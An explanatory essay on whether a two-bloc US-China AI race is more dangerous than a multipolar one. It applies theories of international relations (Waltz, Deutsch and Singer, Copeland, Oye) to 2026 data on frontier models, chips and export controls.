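# Whether a two-bloc AI race is more dangerous than a multipolar one

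## What a two-bloc race and a multipolar race are

An AI race is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. In a two-bloc race, each developer sides with one of two leading states, in practice the United States or China. In a multipolar race, many states and companies compete without dividing into two blocs. Researchers disagree about which kind of race makes advanced AI more dangerous. Their dispute grew out of an older one about war. In 1964 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers keep the peace better than several, and theorists have debated the claim since.

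The answer affects whether the United States and its allies should pool their chips, researchers and money in one AI project. Pooling would help if the danger comes mainly from the number of competitors, because it would turn several racers into one. But if the danger comes mainly from a world split into two hostile camps, the project would deepen the split and give China a reason to gather partners of its own. France and South Korea face a similar choice when they decide whether to pay for their own models or rely on an ally's.

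### Poles, blocs and hedgers

A pole is a state far more powerful than all others except its few peers. A bipolar world has two poles and a multipolar world has three or more. A bloc is a group of states, together with their companies, that follows one leading state on security or technology. Polarization is the degree to which states have sorted themselves into opposed blocs.

The number of poles depends on how power is spread among states, while polarization depends on which states side with each other, and either can change without the other. Europe in 1914 had at least five great powers, most of them tied to one of two alliances, so it was both multipolar and highly polarized. The Cold War had the same two poles throughout, but China left the Soviet camp around 1960 and by the 1970s was cooperating with the United States against the Soviet Union.

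Two great powers can therefore exist without two tight blocs. The United States and China could lead in AI by a wide margin while most other countries bought models from both and joined neither. A hedger is a state that keeps working ties with both rivals and commits to neither. Malaysia comes close to being one. Its data centres have run American chips for Chinese customers, while its government has been preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and the coverage linked to it.

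The allied project in the example above would raise polarization but leave the number of poles at two. An argument that two great powers are safer than five does not directly support the project, because that argument concerns the number of great powers, and the project changes only how firmly other states attach themselves to one of those powers.

A separate literature, on a different question, uses "multipolar" to mean a world with many powerful AI systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use it this way when they ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future.

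### Companies and states

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models near the most capable in existence. Nearly all of them are companies, so there is a race between companies as well as one between states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the two superpowers and one between about five companies. He says there could be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen.

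His uncertainty about the company count is reasonable, because the count depends on the cutoff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists organizations by the number of notable models they released in 2025, using a dataset whose curators pick models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. Eleven companies released three or more. Five are American: OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5) and Meta (3). Five are Chinese: Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.AI (3 each). The last is South Korea's LG, with 4. Leaving LG aside, the list contains two competitors if one counts states and ten if one counts companies, so people who call the race bipolar and people who call it crowded may be looking at the same data.

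The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, makes the comparison less dependent on the cutoff. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for the use of frontier models near 1,150, which corresponds to almost nine equal companies. The same calculation on Stanford HAI's counts of model releases by country gives about 2.3 equal countries. Because usage and releases are different measures, only the rough contrast between the two figures is meaningful.

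A government can license the companies on its territory, merge them or order them to stop, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Ten companies under two governments are therefore a different problem from ten states, at least where the governments choose to use their powers. Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states also affect each other. Ferguson expects that a calmer relationship between the superpowers would ease the pressure on the leading American companies to behave ruthlessly. As an example of companies influencing governments, he cites an industry-backed political committee that opposes AI rules on the grounds that they would help China take the lead.

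### What counts as dangerous

Much of the fear concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in arguments about who should build it and in what company:

- War, or a crisis that could lead to war, when competition over AI sharpens a conflict between states.
- Loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A race makes this likelier if developers skip tests or release systems early for fear of falling behind.
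- Sabotage or preventive attack, when a state that expects to lose strikes a rival's data centres, or corrupts its models, while it still can.
- Domination by one winner, who would need a decisive advantage, that is, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

Changing the structure of the race can lower one of these dangers and raise another. Merging ten companies into two national projects might reduce the pressure to skip tests, since each project would have one rival to watch instead of nine. But it would also give each state a single obvious target to attack and give the winning project more power. Spreading capability among many states makes domination harder, because the others can combine against a leader, but it also creates more places where a careless developer could lose control of a system.

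Much of the disagreement is therefore about which danger deserves the most weight. An analyst who thinks current safety methods will probably fail under time pressure will care most about how many racers there are and how intensely they compete. One who thinks the methods will probably work has more reason to worry about who holds the finished system. The two could agree on every fact about the present race and still recommend opposite policies.

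### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

The United States leads in the number of notable AI models, and China is the only country near it. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Ferguson also points to Europe's weakness, saying that the best model from its one real contender, the French company Mistral, ranked 114th on a public leaderboard.

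Both countries have several developers competing for the lead. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described several organizations in each country near the edge of AI capabilities by March 2026. The Chinese group has since grown. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a company known for food delivery, had built a model on a par with those OpenAI and Anthropic released that February. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made processors.

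The race is more lopsided in chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the independent research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On these figures, the race may not have two poles at all.

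The chip figures, however, count hardware by where it ended up, and Chinese companies also rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences aimed at restricting this. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the interval between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas computing power. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

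Neither the United States nor China controls the whole AI supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so Akimitsu gives that market the maximum score of 10,000 on an index of market concentration. China holds a similar position in gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, with a score near 9,800. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not poles by any definition, yet each can interrupt the race, a fact that a simple count of great powers leaves out.

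The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to state because the published figures seem to contradict one another. Some show a very small gap. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's top model a lead of 2.7 percent as of March 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as almost gone, citing front-end coding tests in which K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models.

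The gap looks larger when measured in time. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, shows that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Kimi K3 did poorly outside coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier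 US models by a wide margin*.

On Epoch AI's index, the same gap can be described as a few percent or several months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about 6 percent behind the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in April, more than seven months before the Chinese model's release. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, had scored 125.8, so the 6 percent gap equaled a third of all the progress between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Percentage differences in benchmark scores make the trailing model look closer than it is, at least when the scale starts far below the models that anyone still uses. Lags in months are a better guide to a race, where the issue is what a leader could do before the runner-up catches up.

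China is a clear second, four to eight months behind the leader, and no third country comes close. Whether this is a race between two or a race with one leader depends on how much the leader can do in half a year. If AI improves slowly, a rival six months behind is practically level, but if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, half a year might be long enough to gain a decisive advantage.

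Most accounts describe the field as a duopoly, and the figures above mostly support this. The London think tank Chatham House accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier today, but argues that the AI industry may become multipolar and fragmented. It gives four reasons. Military spending is funding AI companies in the European Union, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. American AI companies are drawing closer to their own government, which makes foreign buyers uneasy about relying on them. Governments elsewhere want suppliers that neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off, even if they cost more. And if investors lose patience with the enormous cost of frontier models, attention could shift to cheap open models that are good enough for most uses.

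Chatham House separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through economies and find applications for it. It expects smaller countries to do better at spreading and applying AI than at building the most capable models, though it calls its projections speculative. A nationally controlled chatbot in France or South Korea adds little to the risk that someone loses control of a system more capable than any before it, because that risk arises where developers build the most advanced models. But Ukraine or Israel could build weapons on models a year or two out of date and still change how a crisis unfolds, so the race could become multipolar for military risks long before it does for the risk of losing control.

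## The argument that two poles are more stable than many

Classical realism, the leading school of international relations in the 1950s, favoured several great powers over two because states could regroup against whichever one grew too strong. Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and rebuilt the case in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Karl Deutsch and David Singer defended the multipolar view, also in 1964. Hart, in the profile *Waltz, Kenneth N*, credits Waltz with setting off two decades of debate, much of it statistical.

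Waltz takes as given that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must provide its own security. The weapons one state buys for defence worry its neighbours, who then buy more. He asks how the number of great powers changes these effects.

### What Waltz meant by stability

Waltz thought a stable system could still be violent. In 1964 he judged stability by how long a system lasted and how peacefully it adjusted to change. In 1979 he narrowed the term to mean that no ruler emerged above the states and the number of great powers stayed the same. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he asked more simply how the number of great powers affects the frequency of war. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he accepted that how long a system lasts and how peaceful it is are different things. Multipolar Europe had lasted about three centuries despite frequent war, while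 the two-power world had lasted less than fifty years but kept the peace between its two leading states.

None of these definitions rules out crises or smaller wars. The Korean War killed more than two million people, and the world remained bipolar. Waltz even thought a lack of crises was more worrying than crises themselves, because a crisis happens when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. He saw the early Cold War as a series of such responses. The United States responded to communist guerrillas in Greece with the Truman Doctrine, and to tighter Soviet control of Eastern Europe with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. The Soviet Union responded to the plan for a West German state by blockading Berlin.

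Waltz's argument therefore applies directly only to the dangers of war and preventive attack in an AI race. If the United States and China never fought but both lost control of their AI systems, the race would still have been stable in his sense, at least until the systems upset the balance of power. Whether two poles also make loss of control less likely depends on how each of his mechanisms works when the rivals are building AI.

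### Attention, responsibility and misjudgment

In a two-power world no region is peripheral, because each power treats a loss for itself as a gain for the other and so responds to trouble anywhere. Waltz argues that Neville Chamberlain could call Czechoslovakia a faraway country whose people the British knew nothing about in 1938, but Harry Truman could not say the same about Korea when the North invaded the South in 1950, because the United States had to know about the Koreans or quickly find out.

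The AI race already works this way in places. American officials now care which companies rent computing power in Malaysian data centres, and few in Washington would if China were not the other competitor. But rivalry draws each power's attention to whatever could help the other. It gives neither a reason to monitor a careless laboratory in a third country that could build a dangerous system, if neither expects to gain or lose from that system.

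With only two powers, as in the Cold War, each also knows that it has to stop the other's aggression itself. With several, each can hope that another will stop an aggressor, and the aggressor can hope that nobody will. Waltz thought that Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler gambled on this.

The corresponding tasks in AI include testing models for dangerous abilities and learning how to keep advanced systems under control. If only two states could do this work, each would know that it could not wait for a third to do it. But Waltz's powers served their own interests by blocking each other, whereas safety research also helps the rival. The United States might hesitate to fund results that Chinese developers can read for free. Two states still have less room than ten to leave the work to others, so the mechanism probably still operates, though more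 weakly.

With fewer powers, there is also less to misjudge. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), wrote that uncertainty about who is stronger multiplies as the number of states grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. Two powers form only one pair to assess, while five form 10 pairs and can split into two opposing camps in 15 ways, and ten form 45 pairs and can split in 511 ways.

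That count assumes that a state can measure any single rival fairly well, which was hard enough with missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. AI is harder to measure. A satellite can find a data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but it cannot photograph a better training method, and a developer can keep its best model to itself. Estimates of China's lag differ by months even for models that anyone can test, and the number of smuggled chips is even more uncertain. In a two-bloc race, each power would have far less guessing to do about who will side with whom and could put most of its analysts to work on its one main rival, but it would still be poorly informed about that rival.

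### Balancing by one's own strength

A state can counter a rival by building up its own strength, which theorists call internal balancing, or by gaining allies, which they call external balancing. With three or more great powers, states do both. With two, no third power is large enough to change the balance of power, so each relies on its own efforts. Waltz considered this an advantage because a government can judge its own factories and soldiers better than it can judge an ally's loyalty.

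Waltz expected two powers to stay balanced by building up their own strength. In AI, that means buying more chips, training larger models and deploying them sooner, so the same mechanism would also push both powers to race.

He admitted that bipolar powers overreact, but argued that multipolar powers miscalculate, which is worse because it lets events drift until the great powers have to fight. Overreaction, he wrote, "at worst" leads to spending on unneeded arms and perhaps some limited wars. This ranking is defensible for missiles, because an extra missile adds little danger until somebody launches it. An extra AI system can do harm without anyone deciding to attack, if its builders rushed the tests and cannot correct it afterwards. Where the main fear is loss of control, overreaction may well be the worse error.

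Waltz's defenders can reply that great powers in a multipolar world also build up their strength, so the objection counts against two poles only if two rivals race harder than several do. Waltz's theory does not settle whether they do. Governments can also compete in ways that add little risk, for example by protecting their data centres or by building systems reliable enough for an army to trust. And Waltz believed that the powers in a two-power world correct their mistakes because the penalties for recklessness are so plain. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union, both isolationist by tradition and famous for impulsive behaviour, became cautious in the cases that mattered most. But that caution developed over years that included the Berlin and Cuban crises, and governments may not have years to learn if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

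Whether the build-up ever ends depends partly on the weapon. Waltz called conventional weapons relative because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with everyone else's, so it must keep comparing. Nuclear weapons are absolute because once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads don't make it safer or its rival less safe. AI looks relative so far, since nobody has identified a level of capability at which a developer could safely ignore its rival's next model.

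China or the United States could fall well behind in AI without fearing conquest if its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons survived every advance in the technology. But if AI made it possible to track missile submarines or disable launch systems, each side would again have to match the other. A clear stopping point also did not end the nuclear buildup. Waltz conceded that the superpowers kept adding weapons long after they had enough, and he thought the explanation lay inside the two countries.

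### Leaders who can overrule their allies

Allies of roughly equal strength can drag each other into war, a pattern that Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder later called chain-ganging. In 1914 Russia could not let Germany defeat France, and Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse because that would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. According to Waltz, the weaker or more adventurous partner tends to set its side's policy in a crisis.

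Waltz contrasted this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without first consulting the United States. Washington opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so because Britain and France depended on the United States for their security far more than it depended on them. Waltz concluded that fixed alliances give the leader of each bloc more freedom to choose its strategy, while in a multipolar world each state must keep its partners happy because they can switch sides.

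In AI, this would let the United States slow down or make a deal with China without asking its smaller partners first. Neither France nor South Korea could force it to keep racing. But the argument assumes that the smaller partners' help matters little, and some of America's partners matter a great deal. Because the race depends on TSMC and ASML, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments have more influence over it than Britain had over American strategy in 1956. They could use that influence to demand restraint as easily as to encourage recklessness.

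Companies may constrain a bloc leader more than allies do. An American president who can overrule France still has to deal with five or so frontier developers at home, along with their investors and the political committees they support. Waltz treated each state as a single actor to simplify his theory, an assumption that fits an army under one commander better than a group of competing firms.

Another of Waltz's arguments is weak today. He observed that very large states do a smaller share of their business abroad, so two superpowers have fewer occasions to quarrel and can leave each other alone if they wish. That described the United States and the Soviet Union well, but the United States and China are far more entangled, for example through Chinese gallium and American chips. Each can hurt the other's AI industry, and every time one does, it starts a new dispute.

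### Why fewer parties cooperate more easily

Cooperation theory, the study of when self-interested states can keep an agreement that no court will enforce, gives a separate reason to prefer two competitors. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to meet again, each can respond to cheating by cheating in turn, and the prospect of losing future cooperation may deter both.

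Suppose two rivals have an agreement, and in each round a side gets 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, 5 if only it cheats and 0 if only the other side cheats. Let *w* be how much a side values the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*), while cheating now and facing retaliation in every later round is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is at least one half. But if the other side needs four rounds to notice the cheating, the cheater gets 5 points in each of them. Then *w* has to be at least 0.84, so only much more patient rivals will keep the agreement.

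Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, explains why cooperation becomes harder as the number of parties grows. With more parties, it is harder to find a common interest and agree on terms. Avoiding nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 took cooperation between two governments, whereas in July 1914 it was far harder even to identify the states that mattered and work out what each wanted. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cannot control its own policy, cares little about the future or fails to notice cheating. If each state has a 10 percent chance of being like that, the chance of at least one such state is 19 percent in a group of two and 65 percent in a group of ten.

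Cheating is also harder to punish in a large group. Retaliation between two parties falls on the one that cheated, but in a group of twenty it also falls on those who kept their word, who may then start cheating themselves. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane called this a sanctioning problem in the concluding essay to the same collection. Members of a large group may be unable to identify the cheater, unable to punish it alone, or unwilling to take on the burden of punishing it.

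The strongest point in favour of two blocs, for an agreement to limit AI development, is probably that only two governments would need to agree. Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier, so they could cover almost all the relevant work without persuading a third country. A pause would slowly weaken that advantage, because developers elsewhere would use it to catch up. Oye describes the same weakness in embargoes, where a single supplier can give the target the technology that everyone else is withholding. He also warns that deals among a few harm outsiders, who may then try to undermine the deals. France, for example, might see an American and Chinese agreement to halt frontier training as a way of keeping everybody else behind.

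Having only two parties helps less if neither can tell what the other is doing. Oye says that reciprocity works only when states can recognise cheating and respond in kind, and both are difficult with AI. The United States and China would have to agree on whether cheating meant a larger training run, a secret improvement in algorithms or the use of AI to do AI research, and some of these leave little for an inspector to find. Domestic interests can also make it hard to respond in kind. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's restraint. Frontier developers with billions of dollars committed to data centres would have a similar reason to resist cutbacks.

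Oye's account also requires that one round not change the payoffs in later ones. He says a surprise attack fails this test when attacking is easier than defending, because it changes what the victim can do next. A decisive advantage in AI would have the same effect. A government that expects the first AGI to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation, even if it has only one rival. Oye suggests splitting large commitments into small steps so that neither side risks much at once, which in AI might mean successive limits on computing power. This helps only if neither side can win with a single secret step.

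### How much nuclear weapons explain

By 1988 Waltz himself found it hard to believe that two poles alone had kept the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other so deeply that, in earlier times, one of their crises might well have led to war. He gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons. A state using conventional arms can reasonably attack if it thinks it will probably succeed, but an attacker facing nuclear arms must be sure, since even a small chance of retaliation risks everything. He even said that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero.

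This concession makes the Cold War weak evidence for bipolarity, because both explanations predict the same peace. If nuclear weapons were the main cause, they should also protect a world of five nuclear powers. A race between the United States and China would still combine two poles with nuclear weapons, which is a fair reason to think a deliberate war between them unlikely. But this has little bearing on the risk of losing control of AI. Deterrence works because an attacker fears the victim's response, and a developer that cuts short its safety tests has no such response to fear.

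### The pole that expects to fall behind

Dale Copeland objects that the number of great powers can stay the same for decades, so it cannot explain why a long peace gives way to war when it does. He first made the argument in a 1996 article. In his 2000 book on the causes of major war, published in the series *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, he looks instead at which way the balance of power is moving. No state can be sure what its rivals will want in the future, so a strong state that expects to decline may prefer to fight now, while a rising state has good reason to wait until it is stronger.

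The number of poles then determines how strong the declining state must be before it will risk an attack. If one of five powers has 30 percent of all military strength and the others have 17.5 percent each, the leader is far stronger than any one of them but would face 70 percent if they combined. Only a state with a very large lead would take that risk, and Copeland's main examples had one. Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia together, and in 1939–40 it was nearly twice as strong as Britain and France combined. With only two powers, no such coalition can form, so a declining state can attack from rough equality and sometimes from second place. Copeland notes that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when they were about equal. A threatened pole also has no third great power to recruit, so it cannot restore the balance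 if building up its own strength is not enough.

Either pole in the AI race might be the declining one. On computing power it looks like China, which has far less than the United States. If a lead in AI helps its holder build the next system faster, China's leaders could come to see their decline as both deep and inevitable, and Copeland expects major war to become more likely under those conditions. American leaders might draw the same conclusion about themselves if Chinese models kept closing the gap. Attacking a data centre or corrupting a model would also require much less sacrifice than the wars Copeland studied, so leaders could be tempted to do it at a lower level of fear.

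The three bipolar wars that Copeland cites, however, took place before nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which declined steeply in the 1980s, gave up its empire without attacking the United States. Copeland himself argues that the side expecting to decline started the dangerous crises of the early Cold War, and those crises stopped short of war. In an AI race, the likelier result may therefore be sabotage, threats and export bans rather than war. China's leaders would have little reason to take even these risks if they expected a six-month lag to stay at six months, but they would have much more reason if they expected it to grow to two years and had no ally able to make up the difference.

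## The argument that many poles dampen conflict

Copeland's declining pole is dangerous partly because it has no third power to turn to. The political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Singer thought that additional powers would supply allies and also give the existing powers something else to care about. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), they predicted that wars would become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two poles towards many.

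They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its main features, with no state becoming dominant, most states surviving and no large-scale war breaking out. This definition is broader than Waltz's. Applied to AI, it covers domination by one winner as well as war, but like Waltz's, it leaves out loss of control.

### Pairs of states and cross-cutting ties

A system of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form 1 pair, five form 10 and eight form 28. Deutsch and Singer called these pairs interaction opportunities, meaning chances to trade, bargain, quarrel or cooperate. They saw each extra pair as another relationship that a war would put at risk, whereas Waltz saw it as another relationship to misjudge.

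When only two powers matter, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as an enemy on every issue. With more powers, a rival on one issue can be a partner on another. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but shared a hostility to Israel. Theorists call such a link a cross-cutting tie. A government that expects to need its opponent's help next year has a reason to settle this year's quarrel without escalating it.

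This works only if the states are independent. If eight states split into two tight blocs of four, there are still 28 pairs, but 16 of them are between the blocs, and in those pairs each new dispute adds to the old ones. Wayman therefore thinks both schools may be right, since Waltz's case rests on how power is distributed and Deutsch and Singer's case for cross-cutting ties rests on how states align.

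Counting pairs also treats all states as equally important. Wayman criticises the method of a later researcher, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which counted Finland and Mongolia as a separate cluster in 1960. Adding that cluster to ten others raised the number of possible relationships from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. A count of AI developers has the same flaw, since the French company Mistral would add as many pairs as Google.

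Cross-cutting ties can also worsen conflict. Wayman points out that a state under pressure on one issue may stir up another to split the coalition against it. Many Arab governments disliked Soviet communism, so the Soviet Union won friends among them by arming them against Israel.

### The arithmetic of attention

Deutsch and Singer's other mechanism is limited attention. In a system of *n* states, a government that divides its attention evenly among its rivals gives each 1/(*n* − 1) of it. That share is 100 percent with two states, 50 percent with three, 25 percent with five and 14 percent with eight. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 20 percent, for example, states that divided their attention evenly would fall below it once there were seven of them.

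Their argument depends heavily on this threshold, because the number of pairs grows faster than attention per rival shrinks. If the danger in each pair were proportional to the attention one side gives the other, eight states would be four times as dangerous as two, since there would be 28 pairs, each a seventh as dangerous as the single pair. If a quarrel grew only when both sides gave it attention, the danger in a pair would depend on the product of the two sides' shares of attention. Adding states would then reduce the total danger, but never below half the level for two states.

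| States | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total danger, if proportional to one side's attention | Total danger, if proportional to the product of both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4.0 | 0.57 |

The last two columns set the danger between two states at 1. Their figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how attention affects the risk of war.

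An even split of attention is also the most favourable case for this argument. A government with many rivals can still give most of its attention to one, and allies make this easier. Britain faced several great powers before 1914 but became preoccupied with the German fleet. In 1912 it moved battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea, while France concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean.

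Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. He and his opponents worried about different causes of war. Less attention is better if wars come mostly from spirals of fear between two governments that watch each other obsessively, but more is better if they come from misreading a rival. An AI race contains both dangers. An intelligence service that divides its analysts among seven countries is less likely to start a panic about one of them, but also less likely to notice a secret training run.

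### Whether more rivals slow an arms race

Deutsch and Singer also expected arms races to weaken as the number of powers grows. With two powers, each assumes that everything the other builds is meant for it and responds to all of it. With five, a state may judge that only about a quarter of a rival's new weapons concern it. It then builds less in response, which gives the rival less to respond to, and the arms race slows.

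They built on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model each state increases its military spending in response to its rival's, while the burden of what it already spends holds it back. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, extends the model to any number of identical states. Each state's spending *x* changes at the rate

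−*bx* + *a* × (the total spending of all its rivals) + *c*

where *b* is the strength of the burden, *a* is the strength of the reaction to each rival and *c* stands for everything else. Spending settles at a finite level only if (*n* − 1)*a* is less than *b*.

If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.3, spending settles at about 1.4 times *c* with two states, 2.5 times with three and 10 times with four. With five, it grows without limit. Martins concludes that no international system can remain stable with an arbitrary number of members, contrary to what Deutsch and Singer expected.

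The disagreement comes from different assumptions about *a*. Martins keeps *a* the same for every rival, however many there are. If each state responds only to the part of a build-up aimed at it, *a* shrinks to *a*/(*n* − 1), and the condition for stability becomes *a* < *b*, the same as for two states. Extra rivals then don't make the race worse, but they don't make it gentler either. It would become gentler only if governments also overlooked part of what their rivals aim at them, which is not a reassuring source of stability.

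In practice, governments have sometimes armed against the combined strength of their rivals. From 1889 Britain's policy was to keep a navy as strong as the next two largest combined. Richardson's estimates for ten countries in 1935 also give little support to the idea that many poles dampen conflict. He used British radio and the *Glasgow Herald* to judge how strongly each country reacted to the others. When a researcher ran those estimates on a computer decades later, military spending in the simulation grew explosively. Richardson knew the model was crude and said it described what people would do if they did not stop to think. It leaves out bargaining, and the estimates probably understate how far high military spending discourages further spending.

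### Their long-run caveat

Deutsch and Singer concluded that multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves. In a system that runs on balance-of-power rules, states occasionally lose wars and disappear, and new ones may not replace them. Italy, for example, had 70 or 80 city states in 1300 but only 10 by 1527. Deutsch and Singer still thought tight bipolar systems looked considerably less stable over both the short and the long run.

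Deutsch and Singer therefore thought a more multipolar world in the 1960s could give governments time to find a better basis for order, but only if they could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted many independent governments but few with nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a world with many unaligned states and few frontier developers, so their argument gives little support to helping every middle power build its own frontier model.

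### Rosecrance's compromise

Two years later, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance proposed combining the two systems in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future* (1966). He thought each had its own drawbacks. According to Haas's summary in *International Subsystems* (1970), Rosecrance expected a bipolar world to have frequent crises, spirals of hostility and no chance of détente, meaning a lasting relaxation of tension. He expected a multipolar world to have fewer arms races but more conflicts, with outcomes that were harder to predict.

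Rosecrance's "bi-multipolar" system would keep two leading powers and surround them with several independent ones. The two leaders would restrain conflicts elsewhere, and the independent states would act as buffers and mediators between the leaders. He hoped each group would contain the trouble the other was prone to cause, though he did not expect this to end conflict.

Events soon gave Rosecrance's proposal some support. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most other countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In 1972 they signed their first agreements limiting their own missiles and missile defences. Détente was possible with two poles, contrary to his expectation, but it came as the blocs were loosening, which fits his larger idea. Fear of nuclear war and the cost of the arms race are also plausible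 explanations.

A bi-multipolar AI race would have two countries at the frontier and many others hedging between them, somewhat like the world in late 2026. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the wider distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity", with a few states well ahead and capable middle powers gaining ground. It cites the Brazilian finance minister's remark that his country is too big to choose partners. The Center also warns that American efforts to build a large coalition against China would probably fail and might raise the risk of direct conflict.

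Such a system has no obvious way to sustain itself. Each leading power gains by persuading a hedging state to join its side, and every success leaves fewer states in the middle. The two leaders would also have to agree on what to restrain. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, but Washington and Beijing have no equally clear shared goal in AI. They might come to share the goal of stopping others from building dangerous systems, but governments that already suspect them of protecting their own position would object.

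### The cross-cutting ties in AI

The most visible ties between the rivals involve chips. They include the rented processors in Malaysia, the trade in Chinese gallium, and South Korea's chipmakers. South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, while Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China. Each of these ties gives a company or government a reason to oppose a complete break.

An American-led bloc would cut these ties early, and American licensing rules have begun to do so. A serious argument for cutting them is that selling chips to Chinese developers also speeds up a competitor. But cutting them also weakens a restraint on China attacking Taiwan. If China's AI industry relied on TSMC's factories, an attack would damage that industry. The damage would be much smaller if China trained its best models on Chinese processors, as Meituan says it has done for one model.

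Many researchers at American laboratories grew up and took their first degrees in China, and some later return. They know people on both sides and can tell a rumour from a real advance. A secret national project would probably exclude many of them, because security clearances generally require citizenship. However, personal ties may not restrain governments much. German and British scientists worked closely together before 1914, but in October of that year Max Planck and 92 other prominent Germans signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium.

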